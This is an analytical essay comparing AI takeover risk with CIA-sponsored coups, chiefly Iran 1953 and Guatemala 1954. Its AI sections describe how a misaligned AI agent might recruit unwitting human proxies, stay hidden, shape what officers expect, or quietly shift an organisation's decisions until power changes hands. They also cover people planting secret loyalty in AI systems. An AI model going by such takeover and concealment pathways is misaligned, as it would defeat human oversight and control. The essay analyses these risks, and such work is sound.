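# Foreign-sponsored coups as a model for an AI acting through people

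## What a foreign-sponsored coup is and why it is compared with AI

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by people inside a state, usually military officers, to remove its government. In a foreign-sponsored coup, an outside power gets local people to do this. The outside power, called the sponsor, finances, encourages or directs the plotters but takes no open part. The plotters are its proxies. The best-known examples come from the Cold War, when the United States used this method against the governments of Iran, Guatemala and Chile.

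Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now use coups as a model for how a misaligned AI might take power. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. It would have no body or soldiers, so it is not obvious how it could take power. The comparison appeals partly because the CIA also had no army in Tehran in 1953, when it helped overthrow Iran's prime minister.

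### What counts as a coup

Political scientists disagree about where coups end and other kinds of upheaval begin, and a foreign power can sponsor almost any of them. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared fourteen earlier datasets and counted as coups only "illegal and overt attempts" to remove a country's leader, made by soldiers or "other elites within the state apparatus". They still use this definition for the list they keep up to date. "Illegal" rules out ordinary pressure, as when a Thai general advised his prime minister to step down in 2008. "Overt" rules out plots and rumours, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. Requiring the attempt to come from within the state rules out guerrillas, crowds and foreign armies but includes civilians such as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, whose 1962 attempt failed because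 he could not win over enough of the military. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

The condition about the state apparatus separates a sponsored coup from an invasion. Powell and Thyne include foreign-backed coups as long as the foreigners kept to a supporting role. They exclude the 1979 fall of Idi Amin, Uganda's dictator, because Tanzania's army drove him out. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2018* also excludes ousters by foreign invasion. Invaders usually act openly, too. Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist who studies American attempts to overthrow governments, told the podcast Book Club with Jeffrey Sachs that she treats Grenada and Panama as overt cases because the United States did not intend to conceal its part in them.

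Support for a rebel army is harder to distinguish from a sponsored coup, because an outside power can arm rebels just as secretly. O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) treats sponsoring a coup as one of several covert means, and in the interview she listed five: assassinations, sponsored coups, election meddling, the encouragement of popular revolutions, and help for armed dissidents. Help for armed dissidents was the most common American choice during the Cold War, with 35 attempts. But rebels attack the state from outside and have to beat its army or wear it down, whereas coup plotters already hold commands or offices in the state and mostly need the rest of the army to stand aside. When the FMLN, the Salvadoran guerrilla movement, launched its first big offensive in 1981, its leaders urged soldiers to defect. Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup, because no part of the government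 joined in, and they excluded 153 supposed coups from the older datasets on similar grounds.

Other researchers use looser criteria. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, including 281 conspiracies. It also counts coups initiated by rebels, and one update added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded. The looser approach has some advantage for studying sponsors. A sponsor may find officers and pay them but never get them to act, and a list of overt attempts will omit such a case.

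A purely domestic coup looks much the same from the street, but it has no foreign sponsor. Lists of coups are a poor guide to whether there was one. The Cline Center's researchers record whether any foreign government was involved in an event, but they do not try to identify which one. They had to publish a correction after Spanish-language media wrongly credited them with finding more than 300 cases of American involvement. A government's approval of a coup does not prove sponsorship either. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Allende Years and the Pinochet Coup, 1969–1973*, Washington was at first pleased by the Chilean coup of 1973, but that alone does not show who helped carry it out.

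### Iran, Guatemala and Chile

In August 1953, Iranian officers and crowds overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddeq with money and planning from the CIA and British intelligence. Powell and Thyne think the coup would have been unlikely without the CIA's influence, but they count it as a coup because Iranians carried it out.

In June 1954 President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala resigned under pressure from a CIA operation that the Eisenhower administration had approved. He fell because his own officers refused to fight for him, so the case is closer to a coup than to support for a rebel army, although the CIA had also armed a small force of exiles.

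In Chile, the United States tried to keep the socialist Salvador Allende out of the presidency in 1970, and the Chilean armed forces overthrew him on 11 September 1973. Covert American funding and propaganda against him are documented, but whether the United States directly supported the 1973 coup is still disputed.

### The sponsor's four tasks

A sponsor has to stay hidden while it finds people inside the state who will act, shapes what others expect to happen, and pays and directs its proxies.

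By definition, a foreign-sponsored coup needs people inside the state. The sponsor looks for a faction, a group inside the country with its own aims and some means of pursuing them, and seldom has to create one. In Chile in 1970, according to the State Department's historians, the military leadership was already split between generals willing to stage a coup and others, typified by General René Schneider, who thought any interference with the election unconstitutional. The people the sponsor finds need not know whom they are working for. An unwitting proxy, unlike a witting one, does not know who the sponsor is and may believe he is acting entirely on his own or for somebody else.

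Expectations matter because the plotters are nearly always a small part of the army. Powell and Thyne note that civilians often start a coup attempt alone and that the military comes in later and decides whether it succeeds. Officers have good reason to join the plotters or stay in barracks if they think the plotters will win, and to shoot at them if they think they will lose. So a sponsor who can change what officers believe about each other may change the result without adding any soldiers.

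Anyone who pays and directs proxies faces what economists call the principal-agent problem, which is that it is hard to get someone to act in your interest when his aims differ from yours and you cannot fully see what he does. This happened in South Vietnam in 1963, when the Kennedy administration sided with officers who were plotting against President Ngo Dinh Diem, and the plotters killed him. O'Rourke counts Diem among the leaders who died inadvertently in American-backed coups. She describes a White House recording, made shortly before Kennedy's own assassination, in which he talks about the killing and is plainly upset by it.

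Nobody can hide the fall of a government, so the sponsor of a covert coup tries to hide its own role. A covert action is an operation whose sponsor means to stay hidden even if everyone sees the effects. O'Rourke treats plausible deniability as central to covert action, meaning an arrangement that lets the sponsor's leaders credibly deny involvement. They fear exposure, the discovery of the sponsor's role by the target, the press or the public, before or after the coup. Secrecy also explains much of the appeal. According to O'Rourke, officials in Washington liked covert operations because they were cheap, and because someone else did the hard work and would face the retaliation if things went wrong.

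### The question about AI

The question is whether a misaligned AI that lacks force of its own could get a human faction to take power on its behalf or to its benefit. The condition about force matters because an AI that already commanded an army of drones would not need proxies. The system would also have to be an AI agent, one that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser, code or messages, because a program that only answers questions cannot run an operation. "On its behalf" describes witting proxies, people who know they are serving an AI. "To its benefit" is the weaker condition and probably the more important one. A faction could take power for its own reasons, with help whose origin it never learns, and then leave the AI with more access or fewer restraints than the old government would have allowed.

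*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches each of six feared AI catastrophes with a historical precedent. For sudden loss of control, in which an AI rapidly becomes far more capable than people and takes over, the precedent is the Chilean coup against Allende. Chin chose it because an established system quickly lost control to "a powerful and intentional entity with misaligned objectives", and this was hard to prevent and hard to reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the entire coup, but suggests that a sufficiently autonomous and misaligned AI agent might one day orchestrate something similar through "remote coordination".

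The comparison with a sponsor depends on the foreign role in Chile, which Chin does not mention, although one of the references Chin gives for the coup is a State Department page, much of which concerns American money, propaganda and plotting. Chin does mention outside powers working through local fighters, but under geopolitical risk, citing the Cold War's proxy wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan. In the Chilean example, the AI therefore takes the place of the Chilean officers. This is odd because the officers had tanks, while an AI without force of its own would need someone to act on its remote coordination, and Chin does not say whether that would be a person or another machine. The same part of the paper also gives a step-by-step pathway, borrowed from a fictional scenario, in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones without any human faction.

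The analogy is easy to repair by comparing the AI to Washington instead of the officers, but then Chile in 1973 is the wrong example. A Senate committee found little evidence in 1975 that the US government covertly supported Pinochet's coup. The National Security Archive's *Chile's Coup at 50* (2023) calls the takeover "U.S.-backed" but reports a fierce debate over how much the United States contributed. Iran and Guatemala are much clearer cases of sponsorship. Chin also argues that a takeover is more dangerous when there are few signs of it beforehand, as in a covert human conspiracy. Chile fits this point badly too, because Allende had plenty of warning but lacked an army that would defend him. On 29 June 1973, less than eleven weeks before the coup, a lieutenant colonel openly led a failed attempt against him, and by late August dissent in the military was rampant.

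### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Discussions of AI and coups conflate an AI sponsoring a coup by people, people using an AI for their own coup, and an AI seizing power alone. Asking whose aims the seizure of power serves and who carries it out helps tell these cases apart.

*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post that summarises a longer report, is about the danger of people using AI to seize power. In such a coup the aims are human and the AI does much of the work. The post names the leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one. It argues that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse, and that AI systems loyal to a single person would remove that check. It ends with a fictional project leader, Nathan Reeves, who replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, has them build a secret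 loyalty to him into every later system, and finally surrounds the White House with combat robots. Reeves needs fewer and fewer people as he goes along, which is close to the reverse of a sponsored coup, where the sponsor can do nothing without them.

An AI acting alone serves its own aims and recruits nobody. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how companies govern the AI systems they use internally, contrasts this case with human-led coups. A misaligned system might make thousands of small, simultaneous changes to how an organisation makes decisions and shares information, each of which could look natural or even helpful to people there. There would be no conspirator to lose his nerve or talk to a journalist, and people might not notice when power changed hands.

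In the sponsored case, people carry out the AI's aims. It is the only one of the three cases in which success depends on a government's domestic enemies, who have their own grievances and reasons to cheat their sponsor.

The cases can overlap. In the discussion under *AI-enabled coups*, one participant imagines a coup after which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in control, but keep a human leader in place for a while because he is useful in international politics. The leader believes that he is in charge and that the AI systems work for him. The participant says that whether this is a human or an AI takeover depends on definitions, but in the vocabulary of sponsored coups, the leader is fairly clearly an unwitting proxy and the AI systems are the sponsor. The same discussion includes a reason to take this possibility seriously. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust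 the AI, and cannot easily get other people to monitor it, because most people would oppose the coup.

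## Finding local officers who will act: Iran, 1953

Most of what outsiders know about the Iranian coup comes from people who worked for its sponsor. *Overthrow of Premier Mossadeq of Iran* (Wilber, 1969) was the first account. Donald Wilber, an archaeologist who worked part-time for the CIA, helped to draft the plan and ran the propaganda. He wrote his account in March 1954, and the agency issued it as a secret paper fifteen years later. *Zendebad, Shah!* (Koch, 1998) is a later account by a CIA staff historian. Koch had limited records because the division that ran the operation had thrown out most of its files in 1962 to free up cabinet space.

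### Why London and Washington wanted Mosaddeq out

Britain's motive was oil. In 1951 Mosaddeq nationalised the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, half of which belonged to the British government. Britain went to the International Court of Justice, imposed an embargo and sent warships to exercise near the oil port of Abadan, but Mosaddeq did not give way. President Truman's administration opposed a British landing because it might have given the Soviet Union a pretext to occupy northern Iran, and it still hoped that Mosaddeq could hold off communism. As late as July 1952, American policy was to keep him in office.

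In October 1952 Mosaddeq broke off relations with Britain, and its diplomats had to leave. British intelligence still had agents in Iran but no embassy to run them from, so it proposed a coup to the Americans. Montague Woodhouse, its station chief in Tehran, went to Washington that November and talked about the communist threat rather than oil. The State Department received him coolly. Walter Bedell Smith, then head of the CIA, told him that the British might throw Mosaddeq out but would never keep their own man in his place.

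By the following March Eisenhower was president and Smith, now second in command at the State Department, had decided that Mosaddeq must go. The Americans were afraid of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party. CIA analysts did not expect a Tudeh coup, but they thought another year of unrest and economic decline might let the party gradually take over. Oil mattered less to Washington, though the State Department would not back the plan until Britain promised to be flexible about oil with the next government.

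### A general with a following

The CIA could draw on existing opposition to Mosaddeq. He had forced many royalist officers into retirement, cut the military budget by 15 per cent and moved 15,000 men from the army to its rival, the gendarmerie. His coalition, the National Front, was also splitting. Ayatollah Kashani, a cleric with a large following among the bazaar merchants, had turned against him by November 1952. In March 1953 an Iranian general asked the American assistant military attaché whether Washington would covertly support a military move against the prime minister. Wilber lists this approach among Smith's reasons for changing the policy. The CIA sent a mildly encouraging reply, but the general turned out to have no plan and no means of carrying one out.

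That left Fazlollah Zahedi, a retired general who had once served in Mosaddeq's cabinet. The British had arrested him in 1942 for working with a German agent. But according to Koch he was the only opposition figure who had consistently opposed Mosaddeq and gathered a significant following, and he was willing to take the job. The planners assumed at first that he alone had the vigour and courage for it. By late July, after several meetings, the CIA's outgoing and incoming station chiefs in Tehran had decided that he lacked drive, energy and concrete plans, and that they would have to make his plans for him.

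Wilber drafted the plan in Cyprus in May with Norman Darbyshire of British intelligence. Britain's main contribution was the Rashidian brothers, who had contacts in the army, parliament, the clergy, the press and the street gangs. The British had kept in radio contact with them three times a week. The CIA's Tehran station thought the British were overselling the brothers. Wilber's side answered that they were at least willing to risk their property and their lives, and he thought they proved it in August. The two services did not fully trust each other. The CIA kept the names of its two best Iranian agents from the British and offered two lesser ones instead.

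Secrecy was poor on the Iranian side too. When one of the brothers needed an exit visa to brief Darbyshire in Geneva, Mosaddeq's foreign minister, Hossein Fatemi, got it for him. Wilber was certain that Fatemi knew the man was a British agent, and suspected that Fatemi was keeping a channel open to the British in case Mosaddeq fell. In June London agreed that the Rashidians would take orders from the CIA. This gave the CIA a network it could hardly have built in the time available. The British prime minister approved the plan on 1 July and Eisenhower on 11 July.

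### Getting the Shah to sign

The plan depended on Iran's 33-year-old monarch, Mohammad Reza Shah Pahlavi. American military attachés estimated that more than 99 per cent of Iranian officers would probably obey him if he gave the word, but he had not done so. The army took its daily orders from Mosaddeq's chief of staff, General Taghi Riahi, and officers read the Shah's silence as consent. The planners therefore wanted signed decrees, or *firmans*, which would also make the coup look legal. In the final version, one decree dismissed Mosaddeq and another appointed Zahedi prime minister.

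The Shah did not want to sign anything, and he suspected the British of plotting against him, so the two services sent a series of visitors. His twin sister, Princess Ashraf, whom their officers had tracked down on the Riviera, flew in on 25 July without permission. He was furious and refused to see her for four days. Asadollah Rashidian proved that he spoke for the British government by having the BBC's Persian service broadcast an agreed phrase. The next visitor was Norman Schwarzkopf, an American general whom the Shah had liked in the 1940s. The Shah feared hidden microphones, so he led Schwarzkopf into a ballroom, pulled a small table into the centre and sat on it with him. He still would not sign, because he was not sure of the army. But he remarked that he would have the constitutional power to dismiss Mosaddeq if the prime minister went ahead with a planned referendum on dissolving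 parliament.

Mosaddeq went ahead with the referendum in early August. There were separate polling places for "yes" and "no", and he claimed all but about 1,300 of more than two million votes. Koch and Wilber both regard the vote as rigged and think it cost him support among moderate and conservative Iranians. CIA headquarters had helped a little to bring the referendum about by urging opposition deputies not to resign. Wilber thinks their refusal to resign helped convince Mosaddeq that he had to dissolve the parliament.

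Kermit Roosevelt, the CIA officer in charge of the operation, had meanwhile come to Tehran to persuade the Shah himself. On 4 August, Eisenhower departed from his script in a speech in Seattle and implied that the United States would not sit by while Iran fell to communism. The Shah had just asked for a sign of the president's support, and Roosevelt told him, falsely, that this was it. When this did not persuade the Shah, Roosevelt sent word that he would leave in disgust unless the Shah acted within days.

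The Shah agreed to sign and left for the Caspian coast on 11 August, before the papers were ready. Colonel Nematollah Nassiri, who commanded the Imperial Guard, flew them to him the next day and brought them back signed late on the 13th. The CIA probably could not have managed without the Shah. The written plan provided for going ahead even if he refused, but in early August Roosevelt had cabled that doing so would be hopeless.

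### Money and false communists

In April the CIA's director had approved a budget of $1 million, which the Tehran station could spend in any way that would bring Mosaddeq down, provided the ambassador agreed. From 20 May the station could also spend a million rials a week, about $11,000, on buying members of parliament. It lent some $45,000 to a newspaper owner, hoping to make his paper amenable. Mark Gasiorowski, a political scientist who wrote the standard scholarly work on the coup, noted in an article for MERIP, a publisher on the Middle East, that Zahedi got at least $60,000. According to the CIA's history, nobody bribed officers, but Gasiorowski could not see what else Zahedi, who had almost no organisation of his own, would have done with the money.

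CIA artists in Washington drew cartoons against Mosaddeq, and about fifteen of them appeared in Tehran's newspapers in the week of the referendum alone. Some of the propaganda was "black", meaning that its makers passed it off as the enemy's work. Agents posing as the Tudeh party threatened religious leaders with savage punishment if they opposed Mosaddeq, made threatening telephone calls, and staged a sham bombing of one cleric's house.

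A part of the plan that was never carried out helps explain these threats. The CIA had hoped that prominent clerics would create a political crisis, during which the deputies it had bought would vote Mosaddeq out. The referendum prevented the vote, and Gasiorowski reports from the CIA's history that the clerics "were not willing to make the commitments required of them". The CIA was therefore trying to frighten the clergy with people posing as communists while also trying to recruit some clerics as allies.

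### Why the first attempt failed

By 13 August, when a CIA officer last met the plotters, the colonels had a working conspiracy, encouraged by the station and nominally led by Zahedi. The plotters then postponed the action by a day, and the station did not learn of the delay until the evening of the 14th. One of the officers had also revealed the plot. Nobody has established who he was or whom he told, but a Tudeh newspaper had been predicting a coup since the 13th, and Riahi later said he knew all the details by 5 p.m. on the 15th.

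Riahi stayed at home until eight, but he seems to have had soldiers at the most likely targets before midnight. Some of the plotters did their part anyway. One group occupied a telephone exchange, and another burst in on Fatemi and took him away. Others knew that Riahi had been alerted and did nothing. Nassiri went to Mosaddeq's house with the decree of dismissal, and Mosaddeq's men arrested him. General Batmangelich, who was supposed to capture army headquarters, saw the tanks outside and turned back. Zahedi waited for an escort that never came. At 5:45 a.m. Radio Tehran announced that the government had foiled a coup, and the Shah flew to Baghdad and then to Rome.

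Wilber blames the leak mainly on the long delay, for which the Shah was partly responsible. He adds that the plan could have succeeded despite the leak if most of the participants had not been inept or indecisive. Wilber helped plan the coup, and he is probably too harsh on the people who had to carry it out. An officer who saw Riahi's tanks and could not tell how many of his fellow conspirators were still coming had good reason to go home.

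The CIA was no better informed. The radio jeep meant to keep the embassy in touch did not arrive, and the Americans learned what had happened from one of their agents, a colonel on the run.

### What Roosevelt did when Washington gave up

According to Koch, CIA headquarters and the State Department were ready to abandon the project after the night of 15 August. Byrne (2000) relates that for years the only sentence the CIA would release from its own history was "Headquarters spent a day featured by depression and despair." The agency's analysts, who did not know about the operation, wrote on the 17th that no group still seemed willing to act against Mosaddeq. The two senior political officers at the Tehran embassy had given up by the afternoon of the 16th. Roosevelt thought there was still a slight chance. He carried on, telling Washington as little as possible, and later joked about this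 to an audience that included Eisenhower.

The station still had the decrees. If Iranians believed them, they would see Zahedi as the lawful prime minister and Mosaddeq as the one staging a coup. The station sent a report of the decrees to the Associated Press in New York through its own communications. It also took two *New York Times* correspondents to Zahedi's son, who showed them the original. The station then made copies and locked the original in its safe. The two agents whom the CIA had hidden from the British had lost touch with the station, but they made up an interview with Zahedi and got it into print on the 17th, next to the text of the decree. Wilber was delighted that they did "just the right thing" without anyone telling them.

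The station also hid Zahedi, his son, the Rashidians and several officers in the embassy compound or in the homes of American staff. A sponsor that could only send messages could not have hidden them, and Mosaddeq's police would probably have imprisoned most of the conspirators by the 17th.

Mosaddeq's side then made things easier for Roosevelt. Fatemi attacked the Shah and his late father in an editorial that Radio Tehran read out in full, and ordered the Shah's statues in Tehran torn down. At a mass meeting, speakers demanded that the Shah abdicate, while Tudeh members campaigned openly for a republic. Many Iranians had tired of Mosaddeq but wanted to keep the monarchy, and they could now believe that he meant to abolish it and that the communists were behind him.

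### The nineteenth of August

On the morning of 19 August royalist groups gathered in the Tehran bazaar. Wrestlers, weightlifters and acrobats from the city's traditional exercise clubs led them. One was Shaban Jafari, the most famous athlete in the country, who started chants for the Shah. Koch thinks the Rashidians almost certainly arranged for the athletes. People came to watch and then joined in. Many of the marchers came from the poor districts of south Tehran, where mullahs had been warning that the communists were taking over. The crowd wrecked the newspaper that had carried Fatemi's editorial while the security forces looked on, and by ten it was heading for Mosaddeq's house.

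Some soldiers on guard there opened fire, and royalist troops fired back. At half past ten Riahi told Mosaddeq that he no longer controlled the army. An hour later truckloads of soldiers were driving through the city in support of the Shah, and many others had joined the crowds. In the afternoon the royalists took the radio station. Zahedi, who had spent the morning in his hiding place, announced on air at 5.25 that he was prime minister. Mosaddeq had climbed over his garden wall and escaped, and Zahedi's forces arrested him the next day.

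The officers had not changed their opinion of the Shah in four days, but this time they could see which side was likely to win. Koch writes that the Iranian army had a long tradition of waiting to see who controlled the streets. On the night of the 15th a wavering officer could see only Riahi's tanks, but on the 19th he saw a large crowd that the police were doing nothing to stop.

### Who was acting on instructions

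Few of the people in the streets that day were taking orders from abroad. The Rashidians and the station's own agents were, although the best of those agents spent the decisive days guessing what the station wanted. Zahedi and the senior plotters knew they were acting as proxies. A CIA officer sat in on their planning, and CIA staff hid several of them in their own homes. The Shah also knew who was behind the operation, but he was a partner the Americans had to coax, and he did as he liked. He fled without warning, and Smith believed his departure was partly why the first attempt failed.

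The athletes' followers are harder to classify. The ones who had been paid or persuaded to turn out were probably unwitting proxies. Others joined in because they feared the Tudeh or loved the Shah, and they were not proxies, even if a false threat or a CIA cartoon had added to their fear. Most of the soldiers who changed sides belong in this second group.

Fatemi and the Tudeh opposed the royalists but did as much as anyone to bring them into the streets. However, some accounts say the CIA hired fake Tudeh crowds to alarm people. Gasiorowski, in comments that Byrne published, listed this in 2000 among the points still in dispute.

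### The dispute over credit

Gasiorowski is the leading proponent of the view that the CIA made the coup, with some help from British intelligence. The two services wrote the plan and picked the new prime minister, and the CIA spent nearly three weeks pressing the Shah to agree. When the first attempt collapsed, most of the Iranian participants went into hiding and the Americans improvised the rest. Even Wilber, whose employer would have liked the coup to look like a popular rising, called the demonstrations of the 19th only "partially spontaneous" and wrote that CIA assets had helped start them. Gasiorowski thinks this refutes the claim, common among exiled Iranian monarchists, that the coup was a popular uprising. The CIA has also come close to conceding the point. *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup* (Byrne, 2013) describes a declassified internal history according to which the agency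 planned the coup and helped carry it out.

Koch agrees that the CIA was indispensable. He suggests that the night of 15 August shows how an all-Iranian operation would have gone, because the conspirators lost heart as soon as Mosaddeq's men arrested Nassiri. I am not sure that it does. The CIA had planned and financed that plot and chosen its leader, although it had been out of touch with the plotters for two days. Koch's stronger argument is that Mosaddeq's opponents had not managed to challenge the Tudeh for control of the streets, and that Tudeh demonstrations had kept the army on the sidelines.

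Other writers give the CIA less credit. Darioush Bayandor, an Iranian diplomat under the Shah, argues in a book reviewed by The Washington Times (2010) that the CIA's operation failed halfway and that officers hostile to Mosaddeq then stepped in. Reuel Marc Gerecht, a former CIA officer who had read the agency's history, credited Ayatollahs Kashani and Behbehani and said they acted without American help. The political scientist Amos Perlmutter thought the CIA's role was not very significant, because Iran's political forces were so divided.

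Koch contains much of the best evidence for this side. The crowds of the 19th grew large enough to surprise even Roosevelt. The CIA could directly influence events only in the capital, "and there only barely", yet royalists also demonstrated in distant cities where Roosevelt had neither the money nor the agents to start protests. Roosevelt told Eisenhower that the operation had worked because the army and the people supported it, which would be an odd claim if he had produced that support himself.

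The written record cannot settle the matter. The CIA's internal histories are not independent of one another, since Koch's and a third, *The Battle for Iran*, both draw on Wilber's draft. Wilber was not in Iran during the coup and relied on participants' accounts. One eyewitness, the *New York Times* correspondent Kennett Love, thought American spending on the crowds had pushed the price of a dollar down from 128 rials to under 80. But Wilber was already using a rate of 90 rials in May. He may have used an official rate, but if he did not, most of the fall had nothing to do with the crowds.

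The evidence that foreigners directed the coup is very strong up to the night of 15 August and much weaker for 19 August. In the days between, the CIA kept Zahedi out of prison and got the decrees into the newspapers. Without that, the crowd on the 19th would have had no rival prime minister to support. But there is no evidence in the record that the CIA could have brought out a crowd of that size or ordered soldiers to join it. The coup probably needed both the CIA's work and the local crowd and soldiers, so the question of which side was responsible may not have an answer.

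### Why sponsored coups should be rare

In *International conspiracies*, a doctoral thesis at the University of St Andrews, Bennett (2025) offers a theory of what a foreign sponsor of a coup can and cannot do. A sponsor needs willing conspirators, and how many officers are both willing and able to act depends on the local risk of a coup. The conditions behind that risk change slowly and are largely beyond an outsider's control. Once an attempt is under way, a sponsor can do more, mainly by using covert propaganda and protests to change what the army expects. Bennett concludes that sponsored coups should be rare, whatever the public believes about intelligence agencies.

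Iran fits the first part of this well. In July 1952, when the Shah replaced Mosaddeq, the National Front filled the streets for five days and forced him to take Mosaddeq back. Officials who met at the State Department at the end of that month agreed that the CIA could do little in Iran for the time being. A year later it could do a great deal, and Mosaddeq himself had caused most of the change. He had purged the officers and quarrelled with Kashani, and his referendum gave the Shah the constitutional grounds he wanted.

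The theory also explains why the same conspiracy failed on the 15th and succeeded on the 19th. On the first night no crowd was out, and the plotters depended on secrecy they had already lost. By the 19th the decrees had received three days of publicity, and a demonstration was under way that any officer could see.

Other facts fit less well. The general who came forward in March was willing but not able, and Zahedi, who was willing, had no organisation and did not even know the young officers who were to carry out his coup. The CIA brought them together. It also got the Shah, who was able but unwilling, to sign. Bennett might reply that the CIA only matched people who were already there, and the Shah's hold over the officer corps certainly did not come from the CIA. Still, a sponsor that can find the willing and the able separately and introduce them has more potential conspirators to draw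 on than a count of existing plots would suggest.

One case is not enough to tell whether sponsored coups are rare. Iran is also a poor independent test, because Bennett lists it among the thesis's keywords and presumably built the theory partly on it. The CIA drew the opposite lesson at the time. When Roosevelt reported to Eisenhower and the cabinet in September 1953, he warned them against thinking that "we can walk on water, everywhere". Koch writes that John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, was already considering a similar operation in Guatemala.

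## Convincing an army that it has lost: Guatemala, 1954

In Guatemala the CIA had no equivalent of the Shah, whom most Iranian officers would obey, or of the crowd it had on the last day of the coup in Iran. It backed Carlos Castillo Armas, an exiled colonel with a few hundred followers, against President Jacobo Árbenz, whose army of about 5,000 seemed loyal to him. The operation, code-named PBSUCCESS, still brought Árbenz down in June 1954, although Castillo Armas's men lost nearly every serious fight.

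Much of the detail comes from Nick Cullather, a historian who joined the CIA in 1992 and spent a year in its files on the operation. The agency issued his study internally in 1994 and released it to the public in 1997 with many names blacked out. Cullather's *Secret History* (1999) is the same text with a new introduction. For the Guatemalan army's side he relies mostly on the historian Piero Gleijeses, because the CIA never asked the defeated officers why they had given up.

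### The plan that leaked

Árbenz was one of the young officers who had ended a dictatorship in 1944, and he won the presidency in 1950. His government redistributed land and worked closely with Guatemala's communist party, the PGT, which made American officials fear a Soviet foothold in the region. The United Fruit Company, which ran huge banana estates in the country, lobbied against him in Washington, but Cullather thinks its interests were a minor part of the American motive. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) also quotes John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, as saying that the communist problem would remain even if Guatemala gave "a gold piece for every banana".

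The CIA first tried to remove Árbenz under President Truman. In September 1952 its director approved a plan to arm Castillo Armas, and the agency disguised rifles, machine guns and grenades as farm machinery for shipment from New Orleans. The CIA had encouraged Nicaragua's dictator, Anastasio Somoza, to help. Somoza told officials around Central America about the plan, and his son asked a senior American diplomat whether the "machinery" was on its way. On 8 October Secretary of State Dean Acheson called the plan off because he feared that exposure would destroy what remained of the American promise not to intervene in Latin America.

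The CIA paid Castillo Armas a retainer of $3,000 a week, although his record was not encouraging. In November 1950 he and a handful of men had attacked a military base in the capital, believing that his bravery would inspire other officers to overthrow the government. The officers jailed him, and he later bribed his way out. In March 1953 a different group, of about 200 rebels, seized the town of Salamá and held it for 17 hours. In the police raids that followed, the CIA lost every contact it had inside Guatemala.

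### An army the CIA could not read

Eisenhower's administration decided on a new operation in August 1953. On 9 December Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA and the secretary of state's brother, authorised $3 million for it. *CIA and Assassinations* (Doyle and Kornbluh 1997), a collection of declassified documents, puts the budget at $2.7 million. Cullather suspects that the true cost was higher because covert budgets tended to grow, but he did not trace the money.

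The planners believed that only the army could change Guatemalan politics quickly, but they knew almost nothing about it. The CIA had no source in the armed forces, the government, the unions or the PGT. American military advisers saw Guatemalan officers every day but did not socialise with them and could not describe their politics. Albert Haney, the former army officer who ran the operation from an air base near Miami, tried to turn the officers anyway. Articles that the CIA wrote for an underground student newspaper threatened the army with "a terrible fate" if it went on collaborating. Students harassed officers and their families by telephone. An attempt to bribe Carlos Enrique Díaz, the chief of the armed forces, with $200,000 failed, possibly because he was travelling with his mistress and did not expect anyone to recognise him. The CIA also sent a man who had been popular with the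 officers to sound them out. His old friends liked talking about happier times but would not discuss politics, and he went back to Miami after a week with nothing to report.

Haney never meant Castillo Armas to fight the army. The CIA wrote in a memorandum for Eisenhower that success depended mainly on creating "the impression of very substantial military strength". Castillo Armas actually had 480 men, most of whom could not read, and a dozen aircraft, including six fighter-bombers, flown by pilots the CIA hired for $2,000 a month. The agency preferred him to the other exiles because he had the largest group, because Somoza liked him, and because he took advice. Tracy Barnes, a senior CIA officer, thought him bold but incompetent. Guatemalan officers also had a low opinion of him, which was a serious handicap because the operation depended on winning them over.

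Inside Guatemala, the CIA's main proxies were about fifty anti-communist students. They pasted 106,000 stickers on buses and trains and sent Árbenz a fake notice of his own funeral. It is unclear how much they knew about their sponsor, though Cullather thinks they may have suspected that someone was using them. The CIA's station chief wanted the government to suppress the students and discredit itself by doing so. By late May ten of them were in jail and the rest were afraid to work. On 8 June Árbenz suspended civil liberties, and the police arrested 480 people in two weeks. His regime killed about 75 detainees in its last days. Cullather concludes that the propaganda helped turn Guatemala into the repressive state that Washington had described.

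The CIA also prepared to kill people. Doyle and Kornbluh published its lists of Guatemalans to eliminate, one of which had 58 names. The Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, Guatemala, 1952-1954*, a State Department collection, includes a CIA cable of 30 May 1954 requesting the identities of four people who had been discussed "for early eradication". A CIA historian concluded in 1995 that the agency never carried out these plans. Outsiders cannot check this because the censors removed every name.

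### The plot in the newspapers

In September 1953 Jorge Isaac Delgado, a Panamanian diplomat in Nicaragua, offered to sell out the rebels to Árbenz's government. He carried messages between Mexico City and the training bases, and the CIA's field officers trusted him. For four months he passed what he carried to the government. In late January 1954 a CIA officer went into hospital, and it turned out that Delgado had also obtained secret cables that the officer kept in his room. On 29 and 30 January the Guatemalan press published the plot, with documents that detailed the plans and implicated Somoza and a "Northern government".

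Haney and his superiors met to decide whether to stop. They accepted that Árbenz could now infer official American support for Castillo Armas, but went on because they thought the United States was already too committed to turn back. They soon found that hardly anyone believed Árbenz's charges. The Guatemalan government knew what the messages contained but did not have the originals, so it had forged the letterheads, and the forgeries were poor enough to make journalists suspicious. American newspapers already treated Guatemala as a communist threat that Eisenhower was doing too little about, and they took the State Department's word that the charges were propaganda. Many Guatemalans suspected that Árbenz was inventing a pretext to become a dictator.

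The CIA then planted Soviet-made weapons on the Nicaraguan coast for fishermen in Somoza's pay to find, and made up a story about a Soviet submarine to go with them. The press did not believe that either.

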